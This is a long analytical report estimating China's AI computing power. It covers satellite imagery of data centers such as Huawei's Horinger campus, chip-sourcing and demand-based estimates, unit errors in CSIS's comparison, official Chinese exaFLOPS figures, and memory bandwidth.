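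Counting buildings or measuring floor area would therefore have greatly overstated the campus's AI capacity, just as floor area overstated the Fili factory's bomber output. Huawei's largest data center is in Guizhou province, not at Horinger, and resembles a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). Its size does not show how much AI hardware it has.

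Epoch AI dated the work at Horinger from a series of images:

- October 2023: workers began clearing land in all three zones after an official ceremony.
- June 2025: Building 1, in the West zone, was complete, and its fans were turning. Epoch AI counted 42 MW.
- March 2026: water vapor hung over Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4, in the South zone, had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it.
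- May 2026: the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked in front. The total rose to 87 MW.
- August 2026: the fans on Building 5 were turning, which brought the total to 170 MW.

The analysts could tell that fans were turning because colored marks appeared on them in the images. Some satellites record different colors of light at slightly different moments, so a moving blade is in a different place in each color. Gärtner, Wehner and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Site monitoring and activity detection of wind turbines with Planet and Sentinel-2* to detect whether wind turbines were active. The same effect probably caused the marks on the fans at Horinger.

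Moving fans are good evidence that someone has switched on the cooling, but not that a building is full of working chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records colored marks on a few fans at an American site still under construction, and counts its computing power as zero. A lack of visible vapor above a cooling tower is also weak evidence that the cooling is off, since vapor is much easier to see in cold weather.

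The cooling equipment on the four AI buildings at Horinger can support 286 MW of IT power. The fourth, Building 2, looked finished in the summer, but no image had shown it running. The local government announced a completion filing for it around September 23. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers, so it expects the building to start running in late December.

Epoch AI then multiplies capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. For all four buildings, with 286 MW of capacity, this gives 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI lists. Leaving out Building 2 gives the current 170 MW. But the 76% covers the whole district, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier. The three running buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power and 107,000 H100e if every rack were in use, and about 112 MW and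 53,000 H100e if half were.

To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that the three buildings have about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out to 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, including its share of the servers and network. They count each 910C as about 0.76 H100e, slightly less than the 0.81 implied by its commonly quoted speed. The 910Cs then provide about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs raise the total to 81,000. If the 910C has to run 8-bit work in its 16-bit mode, the total falls to about 40,000.

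The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. The interval is much wider than the cooling model's error alone would make it, because it also includes uncertainty about occupancy and chips. Epoch AI's $6.4 billion cost estimate for the site is not separate evidence of its size, because Epoch AI calculates costs by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt.

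Cottier and Bye checked their result against sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so the campus would have about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China. The check is partly circular because they used the same sales data to decide which chips were in the buildings. But the sales figure does limit how many such sites there can be, since fewer than nine campuses of this size would have used up every 910C sold by March.

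### Power per H100-equivalent

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, ranks first in the world. Horinger has about 7% of its computing power but about 18% of its IT power. The table gives Epoch AI's current estimates and forecasts for four sites, including the power per unit of computing.

| Site | Date | IT power | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | now | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
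| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | now | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Google Omaha | now | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2 | now | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Huawei Horinger | early 2028 | 351 MW | 141,000 | 2.5 |
| Google Omaha | mid-2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 |

Horinger, in China, now uses 2.1 kW per H100e. Google's Omaha site should need only 0.44 kW once all five buildings are running in 2028, so the same electricity would then provide nearly five times as much computing in Omaha as it does at Horinger now. Today the difference is a factor of 1.8.

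By 2028 the difference could be a factor of 5.7, because Epoch AI expects Horinger to become less efficient on this measure. Building 6, which Huawei was still constructing in August 2026, can reportedly support 100,000 accelerators of the new Ascend 950 series. Assuming 76% occupancy again, Epoch AI estimates that the building will add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. It assumes the chips will be Ascend 950DTs, which each count as only 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C, but use slightly more power in the estimate. China's plentiful electricity therefore makes up for only part of the gap in chips.

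The second Chinese site in the table, in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an estimate can depend on guessing the chips correctly. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* assumes that the site runs on Ascend 910Cs, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses. If the buildings held Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* identifies at the Colossus 2 site, they would have about 260,000 H100e instead of 123,000, but the fans outside would look the same. Nothing public suggests that they do hold Nvidia chips. But at least one banned Nvidia system has turned up in a Shanghai data center, so a satellite estimate that assumes Chinese chips cannot rule out smuggling.

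### Ajman and Colossus

Researchers have long used satellite images to study nuclear sites, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies the same practices to data centers. It recommends that analysts identify each piece of equipment, compare images from different dates, and check them against public documents, much as the federation's earlier guide to images of a Chinese reactor did. Analysts need images in which a pixel covers 50 centimeters or less to recognize most of the equipment, and sharper ones to make out the small fans on an air-cooled chiller.

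The federation's first case is a data center that Khazna, a Middle Eastern developer, is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in all. It said on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. On April 21, 2025, it said that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

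Khazna's schedule also slipped. It first promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase. That is 26 months after the first announcement, within the industry's usual 18 to 30 months. Anyone who relied on the first announcement would have counted 100 MW over a year too early.

The federation also studied the original Colossus, a data center in Memphis that xAI built for 200,000 AI chips. In July 2024 the city's utility labeled two substations on a satellite image, one of 8 MW and one planned for 150 MW. A third substation appeared later, about as large as the 150 MW one, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced 8 MW, 142 MW and a further 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. The inference was good, but it depended on the utility having labeled a similar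 substation nearby. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment, roughly 200 to 500 MW, included the correct total but was much less precise.

Images were even more useful for counting gas turbines at the same site. The permits available to xAI covered 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing some of them, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines. Counting them is much like counting missile launchers during the Cold War, because the turbines stand outdoors and the permit limits their number.

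The federation's study took its power calculations from Epoch AI's database, which its author had worked on, so it is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method. Its comparison of images with Khazna's announcements and the Memphis utility's figures is still useful evidence.

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because it was difficult to tell from an image how many chips a data center had, what type they were or how much power they used. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show chips, but says they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

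Later evidence supports the federation's view on power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, and Heim and Pilz's view on chips. At both Chinese sites in the table, analysts inferred the type of chip from sales and ownership, then used the type to calculate the number of chips. Converting a satellite estimate of power into H100e at these sites therefore depends partly on an estimate of what Huawei sold.

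### What satellite images miss

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data-center database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% coverage, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). In September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44% coverage, and by late November it had 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. The ten additional sites raised coverage by only about two percentage points while the world's stock was also growing, and the sites still missing are probably smaller. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the computing power in its database by its own estimate of all the chips that companies have sold, so an error in that estimate also changes the percentage.

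Coverage of China seems much lower. Horinger and Ulanqab together have about 204,000 H100e, or 11% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside the country. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two sites, Ulanqab and another Huawei site at Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If ChinaTalk's total is about right, most of China's AI chips must be in smaller data centers or in ones the search missed.

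Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, track more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, not only those for AI, with over 24 GW of capacity. They do this for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data. They report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, and that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW facility in under a year. An image a few months old can therefore miss a lot of construction, and Epoch AI's latest image of Horinger dates from August 20.

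Small data centers are hard to find because they may occupy part of an ordinary commercial or industrial building. Epoch AI thinks that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the world's AI computing. Some large ones are difficult too. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

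Images also cannot show who is using a data center. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, as users along with SpaceXAI. In China, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all data-center capacity and rents nearly all of it, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so the name on a building rarely identifies its largest customer. This matters most for data centers abroad, such as DayOne Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor, the fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's database. A photograph of its cooling units would look the same whether its tenants were Chinese or American.

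The size of the cooling system does not show how hard the servers are working. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

The massive chillers at a large site are hard to hide, as Epoch AI argued in 2025. A country that wanted to hide its AI chips could use a cooling design with no visible fans or spread the chips over smaller buildings. Nine ordinary-looking buildings of 20 MW each would be enough for everything now running at Horinger, but the chips would then be harder to use together on one task.

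Hiding documents would be easier than hiding buildings, and might do more damage to the estimates. Much of what Epoch AI knows about Horinger came from Chinese sources, including the occupancy rate, the completion filing for Building 2 and the number of chips planned for Building 6. Huawei's documents mention servers designed for training large models. If officials stopped publishing such details, analysts could still see the fans, but they would know much less about what was inside the buildings.

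To look stronger, a company or government could also install cooling units it did not need, a trick like the Soviet one at the 1955 air display. Spinning the fans would add little to the cost, but producing the heat would take as much electricity as running real servers.

Heat is therefore a better sign of activity than moving fans, and some satellites can detect it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests trying HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, whose pixels cover 3.5 meters at best. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, describes a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas. Thermal images could show whether a finished building is running, and perhaps roughly how hard. They could not show whether it is training AI models, because a bitcoin mine that draws the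 same power gives off the same heat.

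## Adding the parts: how much computing power does China have?

Satellite images cover too few Chinese data centers to give a national total, so ChinaTalk added up chips according to how Chinese companies got them. The total in its spring 2026 article is 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
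| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Huawei provides 701,000 of the domestic H100e, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine other Chinese companies sold nearly as many chips, about 1.2 million, but these add only 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit sold the most of the nine, an estimated 470,000, and each counts as 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk left out a few smaller firms that publish no specifications.

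The domestic figure depends heavily on how Ascends are converted to H100-equivalents (H100e). At the lower conversion rate for 8-bit work, their contribution halves and the domestic total falls to about 554,000 H100e, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval. The domestic figure has also gone out of date faster than the other parts of the total. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and at ChinaTalk's conversion rate the extra chips would add almost 200,000 H100e.

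### Why the ranges cannot simply be added

ChinaTalk got its interval for the total by adding the four low ends in the table (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.82 million). As with its two yearly smuggling ranges, adding the ends makes the interval too wide. Each part has only about a 5% chance of lying below its low end. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

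The usual shortcut for independent errors is to square the distance from each central value to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. In thousands of H100e:

Downward: √(68² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609

Upward: √(107² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203

This gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million, which is only approximate because the ranges for smuggling and rental are lopsided. A simulation that sampled all four parts together would probably also put the middle of the total slightly above 2.8 million.

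The errors are not fully independent, though. Strong Chinese demand would push smuggling, rental and domestic sales up together, which widens the range. Other errors offset each other, since a missing Megaspeed chip wrongly counted as smuggled may belong in the rental figure. A fair range probably lies between the two versions.

Better arithmetic cannot make up for weak inputs. ChinaTalk says its estimate is correct "within an order of magnitude" and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. This is a much weaker claim than a 90% interval whose top is 2.7 times its bottom, but it seems closer to the truth for the rental and smuggling figures.

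### Chips rented abroad

An engineer in Beijing can use remote access to send code and data to servers in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the result. Those chips won't show up in customs records or teardowns in China.

ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. It started with data centers that these companies have built or commissioned abroad. The largest and least certain is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk then added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and for capacity in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. A few sites have confirmed chip counts, which narrows their ranges. Finally, it multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. The detection rate in the smuggling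 estimates makes the same kind of adjustment, and there is about as little evidence for either number.

Including rented chips raises China's share of the world's AI computing power from about 9% to 14%. It also matters for judging export controls, because chips that China bought from abroad, legally or through smuggling, or rented from abroad then make up about two thirds of the 2.8 million.

Rented chips should be included in an estimate of what Chinese companies could train or run this year, but not in an estimate of what China would have left if Washington cut off foreign suppliers, because a cloud company can end a rental in a day. Comparisons between countries can count the same chip more than once, since a chip in Johor can appear in China's total as a rental, in Malaysia's as an import and in an American company's as property. Some of this capacity is also open to American customers.

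ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of network delays. That seems wrong for the biggest sites. Training needs fast links between the chips that work on one model, and those chips can all be in the same building in Johor, so their distance from the engineers hardly matters. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the article objected. The delay argument is stronger for capacity scattered over many small rentals.

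Better data on rentals would narrow the estimate of China's total computing power more than any improvement in the count of legal sales. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. ChinaTalk wants the government to put it into effect.

### Counting work instead of chips

A day after the first article, Nick Corvino published a second estimate for ChinaTalk using the opposite approach. Corvino estimated how much AI work China does and calculated how many chips that would take. The two authors compared their totals only after finishing, and both had about 2.8 million H100e.

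The first step is inference, which Corvino put at 237,000 H100e working around the clock. The largest category is companies that use AI through a programming interface, at 50,000. For this, Corvino started from an OpenAI report that about 200 organizations had each used over a trillion tokens and about 9,000 had each used over 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, that gives a minimum for OpenAI's large customers:

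(200 × 10¹² + 9,000 × 10¹⁰) ÷ 800,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e

Corvino then put China's use at about 40% of the American total. China's 50,000 therefore implies an American total of 125,000, about two thirds of which comes from a guess about Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others.

Training came next. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which Corvino raised by half for likely underreporting and used to estimate runs at 20 laboratories and state bodies. With research and experiments, the total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. Assuming that training clusters work for four months a year at 80% efficiency, each chip provides 2,336 hours. The rest is division:

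Inference chips: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

Training chips: 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

All chips: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 0.55 is the share of deployed inference chips busy at a given moment. The 0.20 is the share of China's whole stock in use at a given moment, allowing for chips in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Corvino based both figures on conversations and on ranges others had proposed.

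The 0.20 affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. At 10% the total is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Errors in individual categories change it much less. Corvino assigns only about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users, but their 1,000 tokens a day each would take nearly 16,000 at the rate for business customers. Correcting this would raise the national total by about 5%.

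A larger problem is that the last division counts idle time twice. Corvino divides 558,000 by 0.20, the assumed share of the stock working at any moment, but the 558,000 already allows for idle chips. The number to divide is the amount of work in progress, which is 237,000 for inference plus 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year), or 271,000. Dividing that by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. To get back to 2.8 million, the share at work would have to be just under 10%, below the range Corvino considers plausible.

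The demand estimate also fits badly with the rental figure. Companies that pay for chips abroad have little reason to leave them idle. If 55% of the 1,026,000 rented H100e were busy, that would be 564,000 H100e, more than twice what Corvino thinks all Chinese AI needs. Either Chinese companies do much more AI work than Corvino estimates or they rent much less than ChinaTalk's first article estimates, though some of the capacity abroad may also be new and not yet running.

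So the agreement between the two articles proves little. Their ranges are so wide that two unbiased estimates would fall within 2% of each other only about one time in thirty. The authors worked separately, so there is no reason to suspect that they adjusted their numbers to match, but the agreement is mostly luck.

ChinaTalk reports that token use worldwide has been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew that fast during 2026, the same calculation would give 11 million H100e at the end of the year. Huawei, by far the largest Chinese supplier, will probably add less than 1 million in 2026. China would therefore have to use its existing chips much more heavily, and an analyst who kept the 20% fixed would overestimate its stock by millions of chips.

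### 4.6 million chips, or a tenth of the world's computing power

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. (A heading in the paper gives 4.8 million for China, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million.) The figure for China is far higher than ChinaTalk's total because it counts each chip as one. Counted the same way, ChinaTalk's own figures for chips inside China come to almost the same number.

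| Chips in China | CSIS | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 237,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (and B20, in CSIS) | 1,900,000 | 1,495,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,900,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | not counted | 1,195,000 |
| Nvidia A100 and AMD | not counted | 233,000 |
| Smuggled chips | not counted | 378,000 |
| Total | 4.6 million | 4.8 million |

The totals match by accident, because CSIS has higher numbers for the three groups it counts but leaves out the other three. At ChinaTalk's average conversion rates, CSIS's chips would equal about 1.9 million H100e, which is also close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

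The estimates of Nvidia chips differ partly because they cover different periods. CSIS included H20 deliveries it expected during 2025, while ChinaTalk counted sales until Washington blocked the chip in April. The gap for the A800 and H800 is harder to explain. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, 790,000 of them would have cost about $16 billion. That is a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the year from February 2023, which covers most of the time when the chips could legally be sold to China, so ChinaTalk's number seems more likely.

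Epoch AI estimates China's share at about 10%, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's count excluding rentals, though the two rely partly on the same data. In its smuggling study, Epoch AI describes 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of what China has, which implies a total of about 2 million.

A percentage also doesn't show how quickly the quantities change. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the 20 million that ChinaTalk used as the world's total stock. To keep a tenth of a stock that more than doubles, China would have to add over 2 million H100e in a year, far more than Huawei can make. Unless smuggling or H200 deliveries rise sharply, China's share will fall while its stock grows.

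Discarded chips explain very little of the disagreement. Even if Chinese companies had scrapped every A100, A800 and H800 they bought legally, subtracting those chips would lower ChinaTalk's total by less than 8%.

### How a thirtyfold lead disappears

CSIS also compared the computing power of five American companies with a Chinese government target, but its result is off by a factor of ten or more. It estimated that the companies would have 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024. At 4 petaFLOPS each, that is 8,840 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). China's target for 2025 was 300 exaFLOPS, so CSIS concluded that the American companies had roughly 30 times as much.

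The 4 petaFLOPS figure is the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers with sparsity. On 32-bit numbers, which are longer and more precise, the chip reaches only about 0.067 petaFLOPS, because its special circuits for AI work mostly on shorter numbers. The comparison therefore depends on which kind of operation the Chinese target counts.

The target comes from the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with five other government bodies. The plan does not specify a precision, but it equates 1 exaFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A's peak speed is about 100 petaFLOPS in the 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputers normally use. Five of them reach 1 exaFLOPS only if each runs twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit.

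The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), an official report on digital development, gives China's computing power at the end of 2024 as 280 exaFLOPS and labels the figure FP32 (32-bit). The plan's milestones on the way to 300 exaFLOPS were 220 for 2023 and 260 for 2024, so the plan clearly uses the same 32-bit measure.

The target also covers much more than AI. It adds together ordinary servers, supercomputers and "intelligent" computing, the Chinese term for computing with AI chips. AI chips were to provide 35% of the total, or 105 exaFLOPS. The table redoes CSIS's comparison in matching units. Its last row uses an official June 2025 figure for AI computing alone, which almost certainly counts 16-bit operations.

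| Comparison | 2.21 million H100s (exaFLOPS) | China (exaFLOPS) | American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS: 8-bit with sparsity against 32-bit target | 8,840 | 300 | 29 |
| 32-bit, whole target | 148 | 300 | 0.5 |
| 32-bit, AI part of target | 148 | 105 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit, AI computing in June 2025 | 2,186 | 788 | 2.8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, since AI companies do most of their work with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Even with six extra months for China, five American companies have nearly three times as much computing power as the whole country. The second row is as misleading as the first, because it compares AI chips doing work they were not designed for with every large data center in China.

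CSIS suggested that the 300-exaFLOPS goal might be "a calculated feint", low enough to avoid alarming Washington. A simpler explanation is that the goal looked low because CSIS measured it in the wrong unit.

### The Chinese government's own figure

Officials changed the unit for AI computing early in 2025. The ministry had put the total at 90 exaFLOPS for the end of 2024. Six months later the figure was 788, according to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). A country's stock of AI chips doesn't grow nearly ninefold in half a year, but an H100 does about 15 times as many 16-bit operations as 32-bit ones, so a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit could easily produce such a jump. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already been using a scale that gives larger numbers. Their count for 2024, which Gu also reported, was 725 exaFLOPS.

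In January 2026 the vice minister Zhang Yunming announced that intelligent computing had reached 1,590 exaFLOPS in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). How many H100s that represents depends entirely on the precision:

| If the figure counts | One H100 does (petaFLOPS) | 1,590 exaFLOPS equals |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 0.067 | 23.7 million H100s |
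| 16-bit operations | 0.989 | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit operations | 1.979 | 0.8 million |
| 8-bit operations with sparsity | 3.958 | 0.4 million |

According to Gao (2026), *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, the National Data Administration's report for 2025, published in June, gives the same quantity, 1.59 million petaFLOPS, and labels it FP16, or 16-bit. The figure therefore converts to 1.6 million H100s. The 32-bit reading could be ruled out even without the label, because it would give China more computing power than Epoch AI had counted in the whole world.

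This is the best outside check on ChinaTalk's estimate, because the Chinese government did not get its figure from American analysts. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside China is about 13% higher. The two counts cover slightly different things:

- The official figure should leave out chips in warehouses or in transit, since it describes computing facilities in operation. ChinaTalk counts everything sold.
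- It leaves out small server rooms. A notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) told companies to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that threshold is about 170 Ascends.
- It may include some hardware that ChinaTalk ignores. The ministry's definition of intelligent computing covers programmable chips and graphics processors in general.
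- Neither the ministry's figure nor ChinaTalk's 1.8 million includes chips rented abroad.

Operators report their own numbers, which can be too low or too high. A company with smuggled Nvidia servers has a reason not to register them. A local government that has spent heavily on a computing center has a reason to report its full planned capacity. The central government can check only part of the reported capacity. In December 2025 its monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaFLOPS (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), a little over half of the official total.

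Chinese institutions have also found different totals for chips sold and chips installed. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), from a research academy under the ministry, puts all Chinese computing in 2023 at 230 exaFLOPS when counting data centers and 435 when counting the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years. The gap should be smaller for AI chips, because they are newer and mostly sit in large data centers. But the difference is a reason not to treat either ChinaTalk's count of sales or the official count of facilities as the true number.

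The official series has grown steadily since. It reached 1,882 exaFLOPS at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). If the series still counts 16-bit operations, China was adding about 300,000 H100s' worth of computing each quarter. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei averages 220,000 H100e a quarter in 2026, so smuggling, other Chinese chipmakers and older stock would need to supply only about a quarter of the growth. That is believable, which suggests the official figures are not wildly inflated.

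The June total also almost exactly matches the 16-bit computing power of CSIS's 2.21 million H100s. By this measure, all the registered AI data centers in China together had about as much computing power in mid-2026 as five American companies had at the end of 2024.

The government now wants 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). To reach that, China would have to add about 420 exaFLOPS a quarter, 40% more than it did in the first half of 2026. Measured in 16-bit operations, the target equals about 9.9 million H100s, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

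## Memory, networking and software: what chips deliver in practice

An H100-equivalent (H100e) measures how fast a chip could do arithmetic if it never had to wait, but in practice chips spend a lot of time waiting. A processor needs data from its memory and results from other chips before its next step, and software has to schedule useful work during these waits. Two countries with the same number of H100e can therefore get very different amounts of work from them, much as two missile forces with the same number of launchers could differ in warheads and accuracy.

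Engineers measure the loss as the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches on a real model:

u = T × F ÷ P

T is the number of tokens a chip processes per second, F is the number of operations the model needs per token, and P is the chip's peak speed. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter (a learned number) it uses. Training takes about six, because it also works backward through the model to correct it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so F is about 74 billion when it runs.

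Huawei's engineers reported in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that each Ascend 910C running DeepSeek's R1 read 6,688 prompt tokens per second or generated 1,943 new ones. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its servers, each with eight Nvidia H800s, generated an average of 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. In training, Meta reported reaching 38–43% of peak computing speed with Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, and Huawei reported 30% with Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascends.

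| Chip | Work | Fraction of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | Generating text (R1) | 7% |
| Ascend 910C | Generating text (R1) | 10% |
| Ascend 910C | Reading prompts (R1) | 33% |
| Ascend | Training (Pangu Ultra MoE) | 30% |
| Nvidia H100 | Training (Llama 3) | 38–43% |

Companies reported all of these figures for their own systems. Huawei's small lead in text generation means little, because DeepSeek's figure is an average over real traffic and Huawei's comes from a test. The kind of work matters more than the brand of chip. For example, the 910C uses three times as much of its peak performance when reading a prompt as when writing the answer.

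### Memory bandwidth

To generate one token, a chip has to read from memory all the parameters that the token uses. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB if each is stored as an 8-bit number. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). At that rate, the chip can read the whole model about 48 times a second, so a single user would receive at most about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak computing speed.

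Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But the chip also keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and has to read that user's record for every new token. Users cannot share these records, and an agent working through a large code base has a very long one, so memory bandwidth can limit the chip even when it has plenty of users. Memory bandwidth is less of a limit for prompts, because the chip handles thousands of their tokens in one pass and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads.

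A simple model puts the two limits together:

S = min(P, B × I)

S is the speed the chip reaches, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the work requires per byte read.

An H20 counts as 15% of an H100 by 8-bit speed (296 trillion operations per second) but 119% by memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s).

| Operations per byte read | H100 (trillion per second) | H20 (trillion per second) |
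|---|---|---|
| 50 | 168 | 200 |
| 88 | 295 | 296 |
| 300 | 1,005 | 296 |
| 600 | 1,979 | 296 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 on workloads that need fewer than about 88 operations per byte, but at 600 operations per byte the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. ChinaTalk's view that the H20 arguably beats an H100 at inference is right for generating text from long conversations, but the H100 is faster at reading prompts and at most training. A company that owns both H800s and H20s could process prompts on the H800s and generate answers on the H20s.

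By memory bandwidth, the 1,495,000 H20s that Nvidia legally sold to China are worth far more than by arithmetic:

1,495,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million H100s

The H100e count for the same chips is 224,000. The change of unit makes an eightfold difference, and the H20s alone equal ChinaTalk's arithmetic estimate for all AI chips inside China. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one is probably more useful for estimating how many AI agents China can run.

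Huawei also looks better when chips are compared by memory bandwidth. The 950DT has about a fifth of the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B300 but half of its memory bandwidth. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, buyers get the same bandwidth per dollar from both. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone would have 1.4% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Their shares of total arithmetic speed would be about 0.5% and 1%. Huawei is still far behind on both measures, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, raises bandwidth from 8 to 22 TB/s per chip. Huawei plans to reach 14.4 TB/s in late 2028.

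Extra memory bandwidth mostly lets a chip serve more users and does less to speed up the text each user sees. In a 2025 model of the economics of inference, Epoch AI found that speed per user grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore make each user's text appear only about 26% faster. Network delays between chips were another critical limit on this speed.

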